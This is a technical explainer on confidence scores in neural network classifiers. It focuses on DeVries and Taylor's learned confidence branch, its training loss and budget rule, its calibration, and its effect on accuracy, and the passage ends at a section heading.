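# Learned confidence scores in neural networks and whether they can be interpreted

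## What a confidence score is and what it can be asked to do

A confidence score is a number that accompanies a prediction and should be higher when the prediction is more trustworthy. Its main use is to catch mistakes before they do harm. When the score is low, a diagnostic system can refer a scan to a doctor, and a self-driving car trying to detect pedestrians can rely more on its other sensors. Some scores need no extra training, because a neural network that sorts images or texts into classes already computes a probability for each class. Others come from an additional output trained for the purpose. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) adds such an output, a single number between 0 and 1, to ordinary image classifiers and describes the results as "intuitively interpretable". To judge that description, we need to know what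 class probabilities already offer and what else people want from a confidence score.

### The maximum softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, a logit, which can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into positive numbers p that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline confidence score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a baseline that is not easy to surpass.

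A top probability of 0.99 does not necessarily mean a 99% chance of being right, in large part because softmax uses the exponential function. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by five raises that probability to 0.993 without changing the order of the classes.

Training tends to make logits grow. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so raising that probability from 0.67 to 0.993 reduces the loss from about 0.4 to 0.007. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, higher probabilities can still reduce the loss. The probabilities stay high on new examples, even though the network gets some of them wrong.

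Strange inputs can have a similar effect. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line leading away from the origin eventually enters one last region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow linearly with distance, and the top probability tends to 1. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens in almost every direction. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but Hendrycks and Gimpel had already seen something similar in practice. When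 they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%, compared with 86% for its wrong answers on real digits.

Neural networks can be overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues concluded that modern networks were overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models such as ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These models are right more often than their top probabilities suggest. Someone who sees a 0.8 from an unknown network therefore cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

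### Why confidence is hard to learn directly

For most tasks, a network can't be trained directly on examples of correct confidence because, as DeVries and Taylor note, there are no ground-truth labels for confidence. A photograph in a training set may be labeled "cat", but it has no label for how confident a particular network should be.

Developers could create confidence labels by marking each correct prediction 1 and each wrong one 0, but a large network soon gets almost every training example right, which leaves hardly any zeros to learn from. DeVries and Taylor found that without misclassified examples, their confidence output began to give low scores to inputs that should have been easy.

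A single outcome is also a poor target for a graded score, because a fractional confidence describes how often many predictions are correct, and each training example gives the outcome of only one. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) describes two inputs that both score 0.7 but have different true labels, so the score differs from one label by 0.3 and from the other by 0.7. For a group of ten such predictions, 0.7 is the right score if seven of them are correct.

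Labels from several people per image help only partly. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the standard methods for adjusting confidence assume one correct label per example. A few datasets, such as CIFAR-10S, instead record the judgements of individual annotators. Those judgements measure how ambiguous an image is to people, which surely bears on how confident a network should be, but they don't measure the chance that a particular network is right. DeVries and Taylor avoided the need for confidence labels by letting the network receive part of the correct answer during training, with a penalty in the loss for doing so.

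### Ranking, calibration and interpretability

People want at least three things from a confidence score. The first is ranking, with right answers scored above wrong ones. The second is calibration, which means that scores match frequencies, so 80% of all predictions scored 0.8 should be right. The third is a number they can look at, understand and act on sensibly, which is what "interpretable" suggests.

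*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argued that ranking and calibration are independent and suit different uses. Someone who wants to discard the least trustworthy fifth of a network's predictions needs only ranking, since they can find the cut-off on a validation set, whatever the values of the scores. Calibration matters when a person or a rule uses the score as a probability, as in "call a doctor if the risk is above 0.8". *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) likewise treats the order and magnitude of scores as distinct kinds of information.

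Ten invented predictions, seven right and three wrong, make the independence easy to see.

| Prediction | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 7 | right | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.84 | 0.70 |
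| 10 | wrong | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with half credit for ties. Here the positive cases are the right predictions. They form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs with the wrong ones, and score A puts all 21 in the correct order, so its AUROC is 1. If one of the wrong predictions had scored 0.945, two pairs would be out of order and the AUROC would be 19/21, or about 0.90. Score B ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

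For calibration the most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n predictions into bins by score. For each bin m, nₘ is the number of predictions in it, accₘ the share of them that are right, and confₘ their average score. Then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Score A's predictions fall into two of ten equal-width bins. The seven correct predictions lie between 0.9 and 1, with an average score of 0.96 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.04. The three wrong ones lie between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average score of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0, a gap of 0.84. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.28, which is very bad. For comparison, ConvNeXt, which classifies 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly, had an ECE of 0.094 in tests by Hekler and colleagues, who counted that as poor. Score B's predictions all fall into one bin, where the average score and the accuracy are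 both 0.7, so its ECE is 0. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins. A single wide bin would give score A an ECE of 0.22, because scores that are too low and scores that are too high would partly cancel.

Score B's fault is more serious than score A's because recalibration cannot fix it. Recalibration fits a function from scores to probabilities on held-out labelled data, and it could lower A's values for the doubtful predictions without changing the order. Hekler and colleagues cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 by dividing all its logits by one fitted constant. But no function of score B can recover differences that B does not contain. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that reducing an input to a score can lose information, and that checking calibration alone will not reveal the loss.

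In early tests of the maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that it is misleading in isolation but useful for comparing one prediction with another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, wrong predictions had an average top probability of 80%, yet the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones was 93%. The 93% should be read with caution because AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, and this classifier was wrong on only 5% of the test images. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on rarity, and by that measure the score reached 43% at finding errors, against 5% for a random score.

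A score can also rank predictions well because of differences too small for a person to interpret. Jaeger and colleagues computed the softmax of a vision transformer, a type of image network, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The 32-bit version rounded many top probabilities on CIFAR-10 to exactly 1, and its AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 86%, compared with 95% for the 64-bit version.

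In selective prediction, a system answers only when its score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answered inputs. For score A with a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 70% and selective risk is zero.

### Ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs

So far, a bad prediction has meant a wrong label for the kind of input the network was trained on, such as a blurred cat labelled as a dog. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting such inputs as two related problems, and their results show that the same score can work much better for one than for the other. In a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the top probability separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 96%, but it separated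 newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%. The lower figure is not necessarily a defect, because weblog prose resembles newspaper prose and the network may well have labelled much of it correctly.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore divide unfamiliar inputs further. Under what they call covariate shift, the input looks different but still belongs to one of the known classes, like a scan from another hospital's machine, and the network can still be right. Under new-class shift, no available answer is correct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about the label is different from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. In their example, a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an airplane. If the airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs, the network may pick one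 of them with high confidence. Conversely, a familiar photograph that contains several objects can leave the network with low confidence in any one label. DeVries and Taylor had assumed a closer link between the two kinds of uncertainty, writing that a model with well-calibrated confidence should also be able to identify out-of-distribution examples.

Researchers studying unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs often report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. This is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar at the threshold where 95% of familiar inputs pass, so lower is better. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found that this rate averaged above 60% for scores based on logits, including the maximum softmax probability. Researchers also use AUROC for this task, but with familiar inputs as the positive cases, so an AUROC for detecting unfamiliar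 inputs is not comparable to one for detecting errors.

### What would show that a score is interpretable

DeVries and Taylor find their score intuitive for two reasons. It always lies between 0 and 1, which they think may suit systems with a human in the loop better than an uncertainty estimate with no upper limit. They also chose a training setting, the budget, so that the best threshold for separating familiar from unfamiliar images falls around 0.5.

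Both reasons concern the scale of the score, which the paper's detection experiments do not test. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, the AUROC and the paper's other detection measures depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would turn a 0.7 into a 0.49 but leave all of those results unchanged.

Calibration would be more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues link it to interpretability because people have a natural intuition for probabilities, so a user could read a calibrated 0.8 as a four-in-five chance that the prediction is correct. If a score isn't calibrated, it would still help to know that a given value means the same thing across datasets and training runs, because then experience with one model would carry over to another.

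Only studies of people can show how they use a confidence score. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) reports no clear correlation between human and network uncertainty, and treats this as a problem for interpretability. The finding is weak evidence of such a problem, because a person can understand a network's score even if they are uncertain about different images than the network is.

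*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested how five medical experts used a model's uncertainty score when it was shown with the model's prediction and an image of blood cells. When the prediction was wrong, the experts still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The sample is small, and the result does not show how often they would have agreed without the score. Some of the wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who agreed with one of those may have read the score correctly and been misled by it.

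## How DeVries and Taylor train a network to state its confidence

DeVries and Taylor explain their method by comparing it to an exam in which students may ask for hints on any question but lose a few marks for each hint. Students do best by answering the easy questions unaided and asking for hints on the ones they are unsure about. An examiner could then estimate a student's confidence in each answer by counting the hints.

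The training procedure gives the network a hint by mixing some of the correct answer into its prediction before computing the loss. An extra output, the confidence branch, sets the size of the hint. The network has already computed its prediction when the hint arrives, so the hint only lowers the loss on that prediction, whereas a hint to a student helps the student work out the answer.

### The confidence branch and its loss

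The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer turns those into one logit per class. The confidence branch usually takes the same features as input and runs in parallel with the last layer. It has one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and ends in a single logit s. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), converts s into a number c between 0 and 1. The branch adds very little computation. With 512 features, a one-layer branch has only 513 adjustable numbers.

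For each training image the network thus computes class probabilities p and a confidence c. Let y be the correct answer written as a list of probabilities, with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The training procedure mixes the two:

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

The hint is the share 1 − c. The task loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, but computed on the mixed prediction:

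L_t = −log p′(correct class)

If this were the whole loss, the network could reduce it to zero by outputting c = 0 for every image, whatever classes it predicted. DeVries and Taylor therefore add a penalty for low confidence, with a weight λ:

L_c = −log c

L = L_t + λ·L_c

When c is close to 1, p′ is nearly equal to p and the penalty is close to zero, so the network trains like an ordinary classifier. As c approaches 0, p′ approaches the correct answer and the task loss approaches zero, but the penalty grows without limit.

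Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the network's probabilities are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Without a hint, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.609. With c = 0.5, the mixed prediction is (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) and the task loss falls to 0.511. The penalty is −log 0.5 = 0.693, which adds 0.069 if λ is 0.1, for a total of about 0.580, well below the loss without a hint. If the network had given the correct class a probability of 0.95, the same hint would have raised the total loss, as the right-hand column shows.

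| Confidence c | Total loss if the correct class has p = 0.2 | Total loss if the correct class has p = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.609 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.580 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 | 0.235 |
| 0.01 | 0.469 | 0.461 |

For the wrong prediction, the loss is lowest when c is about 0.11, a value that depends on both λ and p. For the correct prediction, any hint increases the loss. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, so it lowers c on examples like the wrong prediction and raises it on examples like the correct one, without needing confidence labels.

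The branch computes c from the image's features alone, without the correct answer, so it cannot adjust c because a particular prediction is wrong. It can learn which features tend to accompany mistakes that produce a high loss, and those features can also appear in new images. If two training images have nearly the same features but the network classifies only one correctly, both get nearly the same c.

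After training, the network gets no hints, because a new image comes without a correct answer to mix in. It outputs its own class probabilities and c.

DeVries and Taylor first tried this on the XOR dataset, an artificial problem that they could plot. Each of its two classes occupies two diagonally opposite quarters of a square. They trained a small network on 500 points, adding increasing amounts of noise to make the task harder. The network gave low confidence along the true boundaries, where points of both classes were mixed, and high confidence where there was only one class. This is the desired pattern, although a two-dimensional problem with simple boundaries is an easy test.

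### Why the plain method needed repairs

The loss above was not enough on real images. DeVries and Taylor describe three problems with training and a fix for each.

As training went on, c often approached 1 for every input, which made it useless as a confidence score. The loss function probably explains this. With λ = 0.1, any hint raises the loss once the network gives the correct class a probability above 0.91. A network that fits its training data well will exceed 0.91 on nearly every example, so high confidence everywhere gives the lowest loss.

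To fix this, the training procedure adjusts how heavily it penalizes hints. The developer chooses a budget β, a target for the average penalty L_c. After each update of the network's weights, the procedure compares L_c with β. If L_c is above β, confidence is too low overall, so the procedure raises λ to penalize hints more heavily. If L_c is below β, it lowers λ. The budget sets only the average penalty, and training determines which inputs get low scores. For example, an average penalty of 0.3 could mean that every input has a c of 0.74, or that 13% of inputs have a c of 0.1 and the rest have a c of 1.

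DeVries and Taylor used β = 0.3 for all their image classifiers and found that values between 0.1 and 1.0 made no significant difference to the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Janus-Shiau, in *Confidence of Out-of-Distribution for Tensorflow*, an unofficial implementation, reports that the method is too sensitive to its settings, even with the budget. But the project's description reverses the rule, lowering the weight when the penalty is over budget. Followed literally, this would penalize hints less when confidence was already too low, and push it lower still. The complaint is therefore weak evidence against the original rule, though it shows that the method is easy to get wrong.

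A hint also weakens the correction the classifier receives. In the example with p = 0.2, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's probability is −5 without a hint. With c = 0.5 it is −0.83, six times weaker, and with c = 0.1 it is about 46 times weaker. The classifier therefore learns little from an example with low confidence, so the network may keep getting it wrong, and confidence stays low.

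Hints can be useful because, as DeVries and Taylor note, they let the network ignore outliers and noisy regions of the data, which may not be worth fitting. But DeVries and Taylor also saw networks rely on hints where they could have learned a more complicated boundary between classes. They therefore give each hint with a probability of only 50%, for example by mixing the correct answer into the network's predictions for half of each batch (the small group of examples that training processes together). The network's errors on the other half are corrected in full, however low its confidence c is.

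Giving hints to only half the examples has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. As the paper's equations are written, the penalty still applies to every example. On average, this doubles the penalty relative to the benefit of hints, so a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.2 in the plain method. The budget rule can compensate because it already adjusts λ, but any calculation of what c should be for a given λ has to include the factor of two.

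The budget rule probably explains why the branch began to give easy images low scores once the network had almost no training errors left. If c is near 1 everywhere, L_c is below budget, and λ keeps falling until hints lower the total loss even on good predictions. With hints on half the batch, that happens at a λ of about 0.005 for an image whose correct class already has a probability of 0.99. The budget then forces some scores down even if the network classifies every image correctly.

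DeVries and Taylor therefore made the training images harder to classify. They cropped and flipped them at random, which is standard practice, and applied Cutout, their own earlier technique, which masks random regions of an image. A dog with its head hidden is harder to recognise, so the network keeps making mistakes that the branch can learn from. They suggest that other ways of limiting overfitting, such as stopping training early, may also work.

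Augmentation makes the problem less severe, but the method still depends on errors. Janus-Shiau found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a highly accurate model was somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than a moderately accurate one, and attributed this to the shortage of mistakes. This is an informal result on one easy dataset, but it agrees with what DeVries and Taylor saw.

### The full algorithm

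The training procedure, including the repairs, fits in about a dozen lines. The starting λ and the size of its adjustments come from Nielsen's public implementation, *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*.

```
λ ← 0.1
β ← 0.3
for each batch of images x with correct answers y:
    x ← randomly crop, flip and mask x
    p, c ← network(x)
    for each image in the batch:
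        with probability 1/2:  h ← c      (hint)
        otherwise:             h ← 1      (no hint)
        p′ ← h·p + (1 − h)·y
    L_t ← average of −log p′(correct class)
    L_c ← average of −log c
    change the network's weights to reduce L_t + λ·L_c
    if L_c < β:  λ ← λ / 1.01
    otherwise:   λ ← λ / 0.99
```

Each update changes λ by only about 1%, but one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128 takes 391 updates. If they all go in the same direction, λ changes by a factor of almost 50, so its starting value should matter little.

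Nielsen's code differs from the pseudocode by computing the penalty from h, where the paper's equation uses c. Images without a hint have h = 1 and contribute a penalty of zero, so the measured average is only about half the average of −log c over the whole batch. When β is 0.3, the budget rule therefore steers the average of −log c towards 0.6. Two developers, one following the equation and the other the code, could both report a budget of 0.3 and get noticeably different scores.

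Another version, from pytorch-ood, a library of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, leaves out two of the repairs. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.conf* includes the mixed prediction and the penalty, but it uses a fixed weight for the penalty and gives hints on every example. It also sums the task loss over the batch while averaging the penalty, so in a batch of 128, its default weight of 1 is equivalent to a λ of 1/128, or about 0.008, in the equations above. Anyone using it would need to account for this when choosing the weight, and would have to add the half-batch hints and a budget rule to reproduce the published method.

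The hints affect how the classifier trains, but the confidence score doesn't have to be c. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, include DeVries and Taylor's method as one of three ways of training a classifier and compute many scores from each network, including the maximum softmax probability. This separates the hints' effect on the classifier from what the extra output adds.

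### The cost in accuracy

Both branches train the layers they share, so adding a confidence branch could make the classifier better or worse. DeVries and Taylor compared three types of network with and without the branch on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house-number digits. They averaged five training runs for each network and applied Cutout both with and without the branch, so Cutout does not explain the differences.

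Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) later tested this method independently in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods. They included datasets with more classes: CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ImageNet-1K (1,000) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K). The table shows their accuracies converted to error rates.

| Source | Dataset | Network | Error without branch | Error with branch |
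| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeVries and Taylor | SVHN | DenseNet | 2.89% | 2.77% |
| | SVHN | WideResNet | 2.77% | 2.66% |
| | SVHN | VGG13 | 3.05% | 2.98% |
| | CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 4.17% | 4.39% |
| | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 3.25% | 3.46% |
| | CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 5.28% | 5.44% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.94% | 5.12% |
| | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 22.75% | 23.41% |
| | ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 13.63% | 14.08% |
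| | ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 23.82% | 24.37% |

DeVries and Taylor conclude that the branch neither degrades accuracy nor significantly improves it, which is a fair reading of their results. VGG13's error rate on CIFAR-10, for example, rises from 5.28% to 5.44%, or 16 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. However, the branch slightly improves accuracy on SVHN and slightly reduces it on CIFAR-10 for all three networks.

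The later results suggest that the confidence branch slightly increases error on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the difference that Zhang and colleagues found is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs without the branch, which was 0.30 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, the error rose by 0.66 and 0.45 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Error also rose on ImageNet-1K, but those figures come from single runs and deserve less weight. Many applications could accept an extra half a percentage point of error in exchange for a good confidence score, but the increase is harder to justify if the maximum softmax probability, which needs no extra branch, works as well.

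### One confidence score per pixel

Segmentation means classifying every pixel of an image, for example to outline a tumour or to separate road from pavement. A single confidence score for the whole image would not show where the outline is doubtful. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) extended their method to produce a confidence score for each pixel.

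The equations barely change when the network scores its confidence for each pixel instead of the whole image. The confidence branch outputs a c for every pixel, and training mixes each pixel's prediction with that pixel's correct class. A penalty on the logarithm of the confidence again discourages the network from relying on the correct classes everywhere. DeVries and Taylor trained a U-Net, a common network for medical images, to outline skin lesions in 2,000 photographs. At 224 × 224 pixels, each photograph had more than 50,000 confidence scores instead of one.

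DeVries and Taylor measured the quality of each outline with the Jaccard index, the area where the predicted and true lesions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The index was 0.73 ± 0.02 for all the networks in the study, including those with other uncertainty methods. When an outline was good, the confidence map showed low confidence almost only in a thin ring along the lesion's border. When an outline was poor, the map generally also showed low confidence where the network was wrong.

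A clinic cannot decide from a confidence map alone which images to send to a doctor, because even a good outline has some doubtful pixels. DeVries and Taylor therefore trained a second network to predict the Jaccard index from the photograph, the predicted outline and the confidence map. Unlike the first network's confidence, the Jaccard index has labels, since the true outlines of the training images are known. Adding the learned map reduced the second network's typical error (the root mean square error) from 0.198 to 0.167. But a map of maximum softmax probabilities, which needs no extra training, reduced it to 0.168, so training a separate confidence output brought practically no benefit in this experiment.

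The second network rarely predicted a Jaccard index below 0.2, probably because it was trained on the same images as the first network and had few very bad outlines to learn from. Images held out from the first network's training might have provided more bad outlines, but the dataset was too small to hold any out.

Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, adapted the method to street scenes and described the training in more detail. They used a virtual coin toss for each pixel to decide whether it would get a hint. They averaged both losses over all pixels so that image size would not affect the balance between them. They dropped the budget rule and kept λ at 0.5 throughout.

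This is a large penalty for a hint. It applied to every pixel, while hints applied to only half, so lowering c reduced the expected loss only where the network gave the correct class a probability below 0.5. In a street scene, many such pixels lie where one object meets another, and Angus and colleagues found that the confidence map mostly highlighted the boundaries between classes. The map is a reasonable guide to likely errors, because segmentation networks often go wrong at boundaries. It is less useful for finding strange objects, which can cover a large area with few boundaries inside it.

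The loss of accuracy was larger than in image classification. Angus and colleagues measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (the Jaccard index averaged over classes). Adding the confidence branch lowered this score from 0.672 to 0.656 for PSPNet and from 0.793 to 0.766 for DeepLabV3+, which they considered a slight degradation. They did not train a version with the budget rule, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the hints and how much from the fixed λ.

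## What the learned number means and how well it is calibrated

In DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, a confidence score c of 0.5 can correspond to an accuracy of 90%, 99% or almost any other value, depending on how heavily the training loss penalises hints. This follows from a short calculation using their loss function. Reading the score as an even chance of being right can therefore be badly wrong.

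### The score that minimises the loss

Suppose the classifier stays fixed and training adjusts only c. For one training image, let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The hint raises it to 1 − c(1 − p), so the loss is

L(c) = −log(1 − c(1 − p)) − λ log c

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1 − p) / (1 − c(1 − p)) = λ / c. Solving for c gives

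c* = min(1, λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)))

The cap is there because c cannot exceed 1. With λ = 0.1, c* is 0.11 when p is 0.2, 0.18 when p is 0.5, 0.45 when p is 0.8, and 1 when p is above 0.91. If p is below that threshold, substituting c* into the mixed prediction raises the probability of the correct class to 1 / (1 + λ), which is also 0.91, however low p was. For a single image, then, c measures how much help the prediction needs to reach a fixed level.

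The branch cannot set c separately for each image in this way, because images with similar features get similar scores. So it is more realistic to ask which c is best for a group of similar images.

Take a group in which the classifier is always almost certain of its answer and is wrong on a share e of the images. When it is right, p is close to 1 and a hint changes nothing. When it is wrong, p is close to 0 and the hint raises the correct class to about 1 − c. The part of the average loss that depends on c is

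e × (−log(1 − c)) + λ × (−log c)

and its minimum is at

c* = λ / (λ + e)

Half-batch hints double the effective λ, so the formula becomes c* = 2λ / (2λ + e).

The group loss resembles a more familiar one. If every prediction had a label of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a developer could train c with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes. Averaged over the group, it would be

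e × (−log(1 − c)) + (1 − e) × (−log c)

with its minimum at c = 1 − e, which is the group's accuracy. The only difference is that the hint loss has λ where binary cross-entropy has 1 − e. Low confidence costs the same whether the classifier is usually right about such images or usually wrong, and this is why c is not the probability of being right.

The table shows the resulting scores for several training set-ups.

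| Accuracy of the group | λ = 0.1, hints always | λ = 0.1, hints half the time | λ = 0.5, hints half the time | λ = 1/128, hints always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

In every column, c falls as errors become more common, so the score ranks the groups correctly, but its values depend on λ. With hints always on, c is 0.5 exactly when the error rate equals λ, so a score of 0.5 means 90% accuracy when λ is 0.1 and 99% when λ is 0.01.

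The last column corresponds to pytorch-ood with its default weight and batches of 128 images. With batches of 32, the effective λ is four times larger, and c for the group with 99% accuracy would rise from 0.44 to 0.76, even though the classifier's accuracy had not changed.

The scores in the λ = 0.5 column are nearly calibrated for accurate groups. Here 2λ = 1, so the formula becomes c* = 1 / (1 + e), which differs from the accuracy by less than 0.01 when fewer than one prediction in ten is wrong. Angus and colleagues fixed λ at 0.5 for their street scenes, apparently without aiming for calibration. With a smaller λ, most scores are too low. When λ is 0.1 and hints are always on, c is below the accuracy of every group that is between 10% and 100% accurate.

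These figures assume a classifier that is always certain. Suppose instead that it chooses between two classes, gives the class it predicts a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. With λ = 0.1 and hints always on, the best c is then about 0.42, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate classifier that is always certain. Two networks with the same accuracy and the same λ can therefore have different confidence scores.

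### What the budget does to the scale

The budget rule adjusts λ until the average of −log c is close to β. This steers the geometric mean of c (the exponential of its average logarithm) towards exp(−β), which is 0.74 when β = 0.3.

The target is the same for every network, regardless of accuracy. Suppose one classifier is right on 99% of its training images and another on 70%, and neither confidence branch can separate easy images from hard ones. Both branches would output 0.74 for every image. Assuming half-batch hints, the budget rule would produce this output by lowering λ to about 0.014 for the better classifier and raising it to about 0.43 for the worse one.

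A useful branch gives different images different scores, and the budget limits how low those scores can go. If 10% of training predictions are wrong and all the correct ones get a c of 1, the wrong ones must account for the whole average penalty of 0.3. Each needs a penalty of 3, so its c is exp(−3), or about 0.05. If only 4% are wrong, each needs a penalty of 7.5 and a c of about 0.0006.

Such a tiny c is unlikely, because λ would have to become so small that hints would reduce the total loss on correct predictions too. The next table shows this for an idealised network whose branch separates right from wrong predictions perfectly. The correct class has a probability of 0.99 when the prediction is right and almost 0 when it is wrong, and β is 0.3. The last column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy.

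| Share of predictions that are wrong | c on wrong predictions | c on right predictions | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 4% | 0.009 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

At 10% errors, the budget happens to suit the task and the score is almost perfectly calibrated. With fewer errors, the network has to use the rest of its budget on correct predictions, so its scores are too low. With more errors, the budget runs out before c can fall far enough, so the wrong predictions score too high. The ranking is perfect in all five rows.

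This explains why the lowest confidence anywhere on the plane rose in DeVries and Taylor's XOR experiment when they added noise and kept β at 0.3. More noise puts more points among those of the other class, so the same average penalty has to cover more mistakes. DeVries and Taylor concluded that noisier datasets may need a larger budget to keep confidence near 0 on wrong predictions. By the calculation above, a c of 0.05 on 30% of the points would require a β of 0.9.

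Choosing β for calibration requires knowing in advance how many mistakes the network will make. Detection tests don't help with the choice either, because their results hardly changed between a β of 0.1 and a β of 1.0, even though the target for the geometric mean falls from 0.90 to 0.37.

The budget stops c from approaching 1 everywhere. This keeps the scores spread out, so they can still be used to rank predictions, but their values are no longer linked to the error rate.

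### Limits of the calculation

The formulas describe training images, so the geometric mean of c on test images can be above or below 0.74. A classifier usually makes more mistakes on images it has not trained on. But DeVries and Taylor masked parts of their training images with Cutout and did not mask the test images, which may make the test images easier to classify.

In *Confidence Adaptive Regularization for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Lu, Bo and He (2021) applied essentially the same mixed prediction and penalty to training data with wrong labels. They gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images a wrong label and trained a network with an extra confidence output. The output was high for most correctly labelled images and low for most mislabelled ones.

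The labels in this experiment were wrong at random, so nothing in a picture of a frog could show that it was labelled "truck". The branch could separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones only if the network had learned to recognise individual training examples, and it has no such information about a new image. A confidence branch's scores can therefore seem much more informative on its training data than they will be in use, so any test of calibration needs separate images. The separation was also much weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The average scores of the two groups were close together there, and Lu and colleagues added another term to the loss to push them apart.

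The calculation also treats the classifier as fixed, while in reality a low c weakens the correction that the classifier receives. Lu and colleagues show that a hint multiplies the usual correction to the classifier's logits by

p / (p − 1 + 1/c)

With the best c for a single image, this becomes λp / (1 − p), so the classifier learns less from a mistake it was given a hint on when λ is smaller.

Finally, training does not find the exact minimum. A single-layer branch can only apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum of features, which may not be enough to give every group of images its best score. The budget rule changes λ by about 1% at a time based on one batch, while the classifier is still improving. The formulas therefore predict the direction of miscalibration better than its size. They predict scores that are too low on easy datasets, and either closer to correct or too high on harder ones.

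### Measured calibration

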